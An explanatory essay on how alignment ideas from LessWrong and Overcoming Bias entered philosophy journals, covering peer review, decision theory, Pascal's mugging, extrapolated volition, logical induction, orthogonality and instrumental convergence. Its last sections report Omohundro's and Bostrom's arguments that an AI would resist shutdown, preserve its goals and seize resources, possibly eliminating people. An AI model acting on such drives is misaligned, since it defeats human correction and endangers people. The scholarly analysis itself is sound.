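# What happened to alignment ideas from internet forums when they entered academic philosophy

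## Forums, journals and the decision theory they share

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what its makers intend. Several of its central ideas began on blogs and internet forums and later reached philosophy journals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will act as if they were maximising a single quantity. Corrigibility means that an agent does not resist correction or shutdown by its makers. Functional decision theory is a theory of rational choice that forum writers proposed as a rival to the two theories philosophers mostly discuss.

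Much of the early writing appeared on Overcoming Bias, a shared blog where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts on rationality between 2006 and 2009. In 2009 he founded LessWrong as a community site for people who liked those posts. A forum here means a public site where members can post without prior expert review and other users comment and vote. The main ones are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for technical work that anyone can read but only approved members can post to. A refereed venue is a journal or conference that publishes a paper only after experts have reviewed it.

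### Checking a claim on LessWrong

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but the moderators' guide for new users says they read every first post and first comment before it goes live. They look for a clear introduction and some awareness of what others on the site have already argued, and they hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard. Rejected submissions go on a public page, without the username, so that other people can check the moderators' decisions. Once the moderators have approved a user, they normally don't review that user's posts before they appear.

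After that, readers do the checking. They vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users who have received many upvotes count for more. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can mark a comment as worth reading but wrong. Posts have no agreement vote. A high score on a post is therefore hard to interpret, because readers may think the argument is sound or may just want to see more posts like it. They raise objections in comments under the post, where the author can answer them in public.

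A newer rule on LessWrong requires authors to put text produced by language models in labelled blocks. Moderators use an automated detector to reject posts that break the rule, including posts by established users, but this checks only who wrote the text, not whether its claims are true.

The site also has a procedure for going back to old posts. LessWrong's annual review began in November 2019 with the posts of 2018, so the posts under review were then between eleven months and almost two years old. It has three phases, which the announcement of the review of 2024's posts, *Are we full of bullshit?*, sets out in detail:

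1. In preliminary voting, users nominate posts by voting for them. Each voter has 500 points, and strong votes cost disproportionately more: a vote of strength 1 costs 1 point, strength 4 costs 10, and strength 9 costs 45. Posts with at least two positive votes go forward.
2. For a month, users write reviews of the nominated posts and argue about them.
3. Posts with at least one review enter a final vote, which guides the moderators' choice of the year's best posts.

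Some users object that the procedure selects for merit but finds errors poorly. One commenter on the announcement proposed a separate review for posts that were popular at the time but now look false or confused. Another pointed out that a critical review still counts as a review, so the first person to criticise a nominated post also helps it reach the final vote.

According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Only 196 received a review and a positive vote total, and the moderators chose 50 for display, about 1% of the year's posts. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The only recorded check on most posts is therefore the comments and votes they received when new.

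### Checking a claim at a philosophy journal

Philosophy journals review papers before publication, and most of the people involved do not know one another's names. Philosophical Studies' *Aims and scope* describes a double-blind procedure, in which authors and referees stay anonymous to each other. The Philosophical Review's *Submission Guidelines* describe triple-blind review, in which the editors also do not learn who wrote a paper until after their final decision.

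Ergo's *Peer Review Policy* describes the steps in unusual detail. The managing editors, who know everyone's identity, send each anonymized manuscript to an editor for its area of philosophy. That editor rejects the paper without outside review if they think it has less than a 50% chance of acceptance, and about two thirds of submissions are rejected this way. The rest normally go to two external referees, but if the first report is negative, the editor can reject the paper without waiting for the second. Referees recommend acceptance, minor revisions or rejection, and must give reasons. The editor should ask for revisions only if the revised paper would have at least a 90% chance of acceptance. At least one of the referees reads the revised paper, and the editor must then accept or reject it.

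Two of Ergo's rules affect papers that grew out of forum posts. Editors and referees may not try to identify an author, for instance by searching for the title. A forum author is easy to find that way, so anonymity depends heavily on editors and referees not looking. Under the policy, their job is "to evaluate submissions, not improve them". Suggestions for the author are welcome, but referees are required to give them only when they recommend revisions.

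Other journals follow different procedures. At the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS), according to its *FAQ authors*, the chief editors each read every paper independently and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting. They then either reject it or hand it to an associate editor, who looks for at least two referees. Referees are hard to find, and BJPS's statistics for 2024 list 1,471 invitations, 598 of which were accepted.

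The best-known philosophy journals accept very few submissions. PJIP (2024), a directory of philosophy journals, lists acceptance rates for 50 of them. The average is 21.1%, but the rate is only 2.2% at The Philosophical Review and 1.5% at Ethics. The Journal of Philosophy publishes about thirty papers a year. From March to May 2024 it received 238 submissions and accepted four. Authors may not resubmit a rejected paper there, however much they have changed it, unless the editors invite them to.

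Some reported acceptance rates make journals look more selective than they are. The news site Daily Nous reported in *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted one of the 403 papers it received in the first half of 2025. An update added that the count left out papers from 2024 that the editors accepted in 2025. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum commented on the post that the number mainly confirmed the familiar point that major journals very rarely accept a paper without first asking for revisions.

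Authors' own reports also suggest that the published text of a philosophy paper usually differs from the text the referees first saw. On the APA survey's *Philosophical Studies* page, where authors record the verdicts they received, 46 of 743 submissions were accepted at once and another 106 after revisions or on conditions. About seven in ten of the accepted papers therefore went through at least one further round, though this proportion is rough because authors chose whether to report.

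Journals, like forums, are now adjusting to machine-written text. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI-written articles and referee reports have turned up in peer review, and that some journals have been flooded with AI-generated submissions.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

Writers in both venues start from the same theory of choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an option has a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of an outcome worth 2, its expected utility is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The agent would choose this option over a guaranteed outcome worth 4.

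In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences will fit this formula if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. For example, a traveller might be choosing between the coast, the mountains and staying at home, or between gambles with these as prizes.

1. Completeness: for any two options, she prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them.
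2. Transitivity: if she ranks the coast at least as high as the mountains, and the mountains at least as high as home, she ranks the coast at least as high as home.
3. Continuity: if she prefers the coast to the mountains and the mountains to home, there is some probability *p* at which she is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble that gives her the coast with probability *p* and home otherwise.
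4. Independence: if she prefers the coast to the mountains, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of the coast to the same gamble with the mountains in its place, whatever the other prizes are.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the agent ranks options as if by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The third axiom gives a way to find those utilities. If the coast has a utility of 1, home has a utility of 0, and the traveller's point of indifference is *p* = 0.7, then the mountains have a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once it is made, her preferences determine all the other utilities.

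The theorem concerns only the pattern of the agent's preferences, so the agent need not calculate anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not prove that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms. Coherence arguments are meant to show this, usually on the grounds that an agent who violates an axiom will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed.

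Completeness needs care because a lack of preference can mean two things. If the traveller is indifferent between the coast and the mountains, she will prefer the mountains once that trip comes with ten dollars. If her preferences are incomplete, she has no ranking of the two, and she may still have none with the ten dollars included.

### Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ on which probabilities to attach to an act's outcomes when calculating its expected utility. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) expresses the difference using *A* for the act and *U* for the utility. An agent who follows EDT picks the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility given that the act is *a*. An agent who follows CDT picks the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if something outside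 the situation set the act to *a*.

A standard example separates evidential decision theory (EDT) from causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose that a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. Smokers will then get cancer more often than non-smokers. Under EDT, that difference counts against smoking, so on a plain reading smoking looks like a bad choice. Under CDT, the difference is left out because making someone smoke would not give them the lesion.

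The disagreement is sharpest in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. As Neal (2026) describes it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a participant faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The participant may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already examined the participant and forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the participant would take that box alone. By the time the participant chooses, the contents can no longer change.

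| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is proportional to money. Under EDT the participant treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. Taking one box makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and taking both makes it 99% likely that it is not:

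- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

Under CDT the participant asks what the choice can bring about. It cannot affect the opaque box, so the probability that the million is there, call it *q*, is the same for both acts:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

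Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the value of *q*, so an agent who follows CDT takes both. The predictor's 99% record doesn't affect this comparison.

One-boxers point out that they leave with $990,000 on average, while two-boxers leave with $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has set up the game to reward people it expects to take one box, and that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both. Functional decision theory also favours taking one box, but for different reasons from EDT.

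EDT and CDT conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. With an accuracy of *R*, the two EDT values are equal when 1,000,000*R* = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*R*, which gives *R* = 0.5005. Because modest accuracy is enough, Neal can describe versions that someone could actually stage, and he argues that taking both boxes is rational in these. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. Participants could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, so Neal argues that even CDT favours taking one box. Philosophers have reached no consensus on the problem after fifty-seven years, so a one-box answer cannot by itself count as a success or a failure for a new decision theory.

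### Following a claim from one version to the next

When a claim moves from a forum to a journal, an author can sharpen it, reject it or drop it. Sharpening a claim means restating it with explicit conditions. For "Intelligent agents will seek power", the author might specify which agents, in what surroundings, and what counts as power. The new claim is usually narrower, and it may no longer support all the conclusions people drew from the old one. Rejecting a claim means arguing that it is false, while dropping it means leaving it out of later versions without argument.

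These labels apply to claims, not to papers. Editors with room for thirty papers a year must turn down some sound ones, so turning a paper down does not show that anything in it is false. The label "rejected" means only that someone has argued against a claim, and that argument may itself fail. One philosopher may reject a claim while another sharpens it.

The most direct way to see what happened to an idea is to compare the original post, any preprint (a paper the author puts online before publication), and the journal article. A reader can list the claims in the earliest text and check the later versions for added conditions and missing conclusions. Published referee reports are better evidence of why a claim changed. Some machine-learning conferences post them, but philosophy journals seldom do. Later citations can show whether other writers adopted the sharper claim or kept repeating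 the old one.

Forum discussion is much easier to trace than journal review. An objection on LessWrong usually stays on the page with its date and the author's reply. A journal referee's objections and the author's replies normally stay private, so a count of visible corrections would be higher for the forum even if referees had corrected more.

A change between two versions of a paper does not show that the journal's referees asked for it. The author may have had second thoughts, or heard an objection from a colleague, a forum commenter, or a referee at another journal that rejected the paper. Omissions are even harder to interpret, because an author may cut a claim they still believe to meet a word limit. The Journal of Philosophy, for example, considers nothing over 12,000 words, including references. Crediting a change to a referee requires more specific evidence, such as a published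 report, a note thanking the referee for the point, or the author's own account.

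## Pascal's mugging, extrapolated volition and logical induction, 2004–2026

Three early ideas from Yudkowsky and his colleagues reached academic readers by different routes. Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny probabilities, appeared in a philosophy journal within two years. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what goal to give a very capable AI, was discussed in a philosopher's book but got little attention in journals. Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics, was presented at a computer science conference.

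### The mugger on Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging* on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the mathematician Donald Knuth's shorthand for repeated powers. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

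Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the best bet. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer. For every god who rewards belief there is a possible god who punishes it, and since infinite rewards and punishments are all the same size, one can argue that they cancel. The mugger's number is finite, so the possibilities need not cancel exactly, and any remainder would still be enormous.

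His main worry was about AI. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of learning from data that favours simple hypotheses. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is *K* bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ. If the mugger's whole story takes 10,000 bits, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Multiplying a number by that probability removes only about 3,010 of its digits, and even 3↑↑4, which is tiny compared with the mugger's number, has about 3.6 trillion. The mugger can add another arrow with only a few more bits, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Such threats would therefore determine almost everything done by an AI that reasoned this way.

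Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation. He objected that this penalty would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop needs less computation. He had no solution, and offered the problem to "any analytic philosophers who might happen to read Overcoming Bias".

One commenter argued that paying the mugger might be as likely to cost lives as to save them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, which is enough to break the tie. The economist Robin Hanson suggested, in a comment quoted in the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*, that the probability that one person can decide the fate of *N* people is inversely proportional to *N*. The expected number of lives at stake is then *N* × *c*/*N* = *c*, for some constant *c*, so naming a bigger number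 no longer helps the mugger. In a 2013 post, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called this a "leverage penalty" and objected that an agent with so strong a penalty would keep disbelieving the mugger despite overwhelming evidence.

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved a related result in a 2007 technical paper. He showed that for a broad class of agents that consider every computable hypothesis, expected utilities are undefined if utility grows without limit in a computable way. An agent with such a utility function cannot rank its options by expected utility.

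### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the puzzle into the journal Analysis in July 2009. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, wrote it as a three-page dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day of life. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days:

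- Expected gain: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days
- Cost: 1 happy day

Pascal hands over the wallet.

Early in the dialogue, Pascal resists larger offers because he thinks the mugger much less likely to return 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability he assigned always fell at least as fast as the promised reward rose, no offer would tempt him. The mugger's crucial step is to prevent this by asking for a single probability that he will keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Once Pascal has answered, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for the low probability.

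Bostrom also stated assumptions that the blog post had left implicit. His Pascal maximises expected utility, has no upper limit on his utility, and counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000. Bostrom dropped Solomonoff induction and the AI, and replaced 3↑↑↑↑3 with a number that fits on one line. These changes made the puzzle easier for philosophers to use, but they removed Yudkowsky's question of where the probability should come from. In a footnote, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with naming the problem and gives the address of the blog post.

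### What later philosophers made precise

Bostrom's Pascal may lose his wallet only because he has unusual preferences, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving up those preferences also has unwelcome consequences. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks favorable, but after 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

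They proved that every theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of these features:

- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- **Timidity**: sometimes a slight fall in the probability of a payoff outweighs any finite increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight".
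- **Non-transitivity**: the theory's rankings violate the transitivity axiom.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of these falls can reduce certainty to any probability above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the first, so the theory is fanatical. Agents who maximise expected value are fanatical if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

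Timidity has odd consequences of its own. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options, where *q* is less than a trillionth of *p* and *N* is a trillion times *n*:

| | With probability *p* | With probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | *n* good lives | *n* good lives | 0 |
| Option C | *n* + *N* good lives | 0 | 0 |

A timid theory implies, for some such numbers, that C is no better than B, because C has a slightly lower chance of producing any lives. Now suppose that the *n* lives in the first column are in a distant galaxy and nothing anyone here does affects whether they exist. The real choice is then between creating *n* lives with probability *q* and creating a trillion times as many with a probability over a trillion times greater, yet the timid theory still implies that the second option is no better.

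Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (*Ethics*, 2022) went further and argued that people should accept fanaticism. This rejects Yudkowsky's reaction in the original post, where he wrote that he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay the mugger. One of Wilkinson's arguments starts with someone who thinks a particular long shot is no better than a modest sure thing. Wilkinson adds to both options the unknown value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can change. If the uncertainty about that value has the right shape, the long shot now has at least as good a chance as the sure thing of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some totals. The long shot is then the better option by stochastic dominance, a widely accepted principle. But if this person studied the Indus Valley and learned the true value, they would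 go back to thinking the long shot was no better, whatever that value was. Wilkinson thinks that holding a judgement one knows research would overturn is more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) found a problem with the general principles behind both arguments. The argument from distant galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking. Russell tests this with a lottery *W*, which gives 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome, so *W* is better than either. Separability then implies that two copies of *W* are better than *X* and *Y* together. Russell links the lotteries with an extra coin flip. On heads, *X* gives one life and *Y*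 gives twice the result of *W*, minus one. On tails, they swap. *X* and *Y* together give exactly twice *W* in every case, so separability implies that two copies of *W* are better than themselves.

Unrestricted separability is therefore inconsistent with stochastic dominance. The argument for fanaticism can be repaired by restricting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The principle behind the Indus Valley argument has a similar defect, because its general form and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson defends a version of his argument against these objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, forthcoming in Philosophical Studies.

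### Ways of refusing the mugger

Yudkowsky had asked whether he just ignored small enough probabilities. Several philosophers have defended doing so, but Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, showed that it violates independence and continuity, two of the four axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below a threshold *t*. The agent may prefer a 1.5*t* chance of a vast prize to a small prize for certain. If a coin toss now decides whether the agent gets the chosen option or nothing, the chance of the vast prize falls to 0.75*t* and the agent ignores it. The agent then prefers the small prize, although the coin toss halved the chance of both prizes. Such agents can be open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss.

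Another response is to put an upper limit on utility. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) points out that the standard axioms imply bounded utilities. The result depends on gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, which the simplest versions of the theorem leave out. Bostrom's Pascal therefore cannot appeal to those axioms in their full form to justify paying. But a limit makes an agent timid, with the consequences that Beckstead and Thomas describe, and Kosonen concludes that we must give up some intuitively compelling principle.

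A more practical reply is that people estimate tiny probabilities badly. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue to test whether this reply works. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest, half have 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger looks at Pascal's estimate and offers a reward that seems to be worth 1.5 happy days on average. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth about 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is really worth over 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem least trustworthy. Pascal objects that someone who knew their guesses were worthless should ignore them, but a more realistic model gives a similar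 result. Allowing for error changes which offers Pascal should accept, but he should still accept a large enough one.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, return to the idea of cancellation, arguing that an agent may discount the mugger's offer if refusing might bring many similar but less noticeable rewards. The first commenters on the 2007 post had argued over much the same point. Cancellation depends on the possibilities being symmetrical, and they are not if the mugger's promise is even slight evidence that he will keep it.

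### Who credits the blog post

Philosophers who write about Pascal's mugging usually cite Bostrom. Fewer cite Yudkowsky, though Balfour does in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue that replaces the mugger's magic with small effects on humanity's long-term survival.

| Work | Cites Bostrom's 2009 paper | Cites Yudkowsky's post |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2009) | – | Yes |
| Russell (2021 draft) | No | No |
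| *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* | Yes | Yes |
| Wilkinson (2022) | Yes | No |
| Kosonen (2022) | Yes | Yes |
| Russell (2022) | Yes | No |
| Beckstead and Thomas (2023) | No | No |

A paper that doesn't cite the post may not have borrowed from it. Beckstead and Thomas developed their paper from a chapter of Beckstead's 2013 dissertation and use a different example. The subject is also much older than the blog. In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The post contributed a finite version of the wager and tied it to a specific theory of how an AI should assign probabilities. The journal debate took up only the finite wager.

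### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, before Overcoming Bias or LessWrong existed. It appeared on the website of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked what a very powerful AI should aim at, given that any list of values its makers wrote down would probably contain mistakes.

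Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he would have asked for if he had known. Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of humanity, and to changes in people's values as well as their factual beliefs. The AI would act only where these idealised wishes largely agreed and it could predict them confidently.

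Philosophers already had similar theories about individuals. According to ideal advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In the 1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati published objections to these theories in Ethics. Sobel asked, for example, how one advisor could know what many incompatible lives are like from the inside and still compare them fairly. These objections also bear on Yudkowsky's proposal, though neither Sobel nor Rosati was writing about it. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson made the connection in a 2012 LessWrong post.

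The best-known academic treatment of extrapolated volition is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he presents it as one way to avoid making today's moral errors permanent. He also asks whose wishes should count and whether those wishes would agree, and compares the proposal with telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. That alternative would avoid following humanity's wishes if they turned out to be immoral, but it assumes that there are moral facts for the AI to find.

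Yudkowsky soon warned readers against treating the 2004 document as a practical plan. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) he wrote that its target is far too complicated for a first attempt at building a very capable AI, but he did not reject the ideal. Philosophers have not refuted it either. They have mostly ignored it, although their earlier work contains serious objections to it.

### Logical induction

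Standard probability theory requires a rational agent to give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, which no real reasoner can do. Someone who has not calculated the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability that it is 7, although the answer is already fixed. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Haim Gaifman had worked on this problem before MIRI did. It mattered at MIRI because an AI has to reason about calculations it has not finished, including its own. The problem also bears on counterpossibles (conditionals with an impossible "if" part), which functional decision theory needs.

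In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI released *Logical Induction*, which treats probabilities as market prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every mathematical statement. The share pays $1 if the statement is true, and a theorem prover gradually settles more statements. A trader is any reasonably fast program that buys and sells shares based on past prices. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

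Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "this digit of π is 7" at 50 cents, although only about one in ten is true. A trader who sells these shares gains about 40 cents on each, on average, and can repeat the trade indefinitely. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner has to bring the price down towards 10 cents, unless some fast program can find a better pattern in the digits. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and chooses prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

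A short version of *Logical Induction* appeared in 2017 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a refereed computer science conference that also attracts economists and philosophers. Its title, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, used a term that audience already knew.

Andrew Critch, one of the co-authors, posted another paper in 2016, which the Journal of Symbolic Logic published in 2019. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Critch proved a version for systems that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. He applied it to programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If each program cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the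 other will cooperate, both cooperate, provided the length limit is high enough.

### Carriers and delays

Pascal's mugging took 21 months to reach a refereed journal, in a paper by Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky. The best-known academic treatment of coherent extrapolated volition, also by Bostrom, came after ten years. The researchers who proved the results on logical induction and the bounded version of Löb's theorem submitted them themselves. Publication took about ten months for logical induction and about three years for the bounded theorem. Theorems may have been easier for outsiders to submit, because a referee can check a proof without sharing its authors' views about AI. The philosophical ideas depended more on a professional philosopher who thought them worth restating. Bostrom also did this in 2012, in a paper on orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

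## Orthogonality and instrumental convergence in refereed papers, 2008–2026

Bostrom named both theses in 2012, but people had been arguing for them on mailing lists and blogs for about nine years. In March 2003, on the futurist mailing list Extropians, Yudkowsky described a hostile AI that devotes all its intelligence to making paperclips. He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because they judge it by human values. Bostrom used the same example in a paper that year. Yudkowsky had once believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. In 2008 he explained on Overcoming Bias why he had changed his mind. In one of his posts from that year, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he argued that for any argument, however good, there could be a mind that ignores it.

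In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and gather resources unless its designers took precautions, because these actions would help it win more games. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless someone deliberately counteracts it.

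The philosopher David Chalmers raised related questions in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, published in the Journal of Consciousness Studies in 2010. He connected them to an old dispute between followers of Hume and Kant, which he did not try to settle. Hume's view implies that a system's intelligence places no limit on what it values, whereas Kant's implies that a sufficiently rational system might also be moral.

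### Bostrom's wording

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), published in the refereed journal *Minds and Machines*, gave the theses the form that later writers quote. Bostrom thanked three anonymous referees and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

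One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent agent would learn moral truths, and that these would motivate it to act well. The objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom adds that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan superbly without being able to grasp moral truths. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

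The instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first is that some things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and would do so for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom takes this to imply the second part, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five examples and gives exceptions to each:

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
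|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | Exact copies can do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with the same goals will go on pursuing them | Others will only trust an agent that changes its goals |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable advisers, or thinking costs too much |
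| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing it costs more than it returns |
| Resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to acquire |

Bostrom thought that even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. He concluded that an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of π would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate possible threats, which might include people.

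### Whether such agents are possible, easy to build or likely

The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. In a footnote, Bostrom says it does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Near the end of the paper, he separately claims that an AI that only calculates π is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

On a still stronger reading, we should treat a superintelligence's goals as a random draw from all possible goals if nobody designs them carefully. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants this for the sake of argument but notes an obvious reason to doubt it. If people train an AI for a task, it may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

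Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program directly. The programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, and clips that nobody is left to use. An AI with such a complicated goal would therefore have to learn the details. But learning requires some standard of success, and any specific standard would be the AI's real final goal. Petersen proposes that the AI could instead learn by making its beliefs and aims cohere. He thinks a superintelligence that reasoned this way would see no sharp line between its own goals and other agents' goals, and so might come to act ethically.

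Bostrom replies to examples like Parfit's that strange final goals are compatible with excellent planning. Petersen answers with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the example. Hortense, who is also indifferent to future Tuesdays, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen argues that she breaks Bostrom's own rule about keeping the same goals. However, this shows only that some strange goals are incoherent. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently wants as much suffering as possible. An AI with a goal as simple as calculating π might also need little of the learning that Petersen describes. His argument is therefore a reason to think some dangerous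 goals are less likely, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent couldn't have them.

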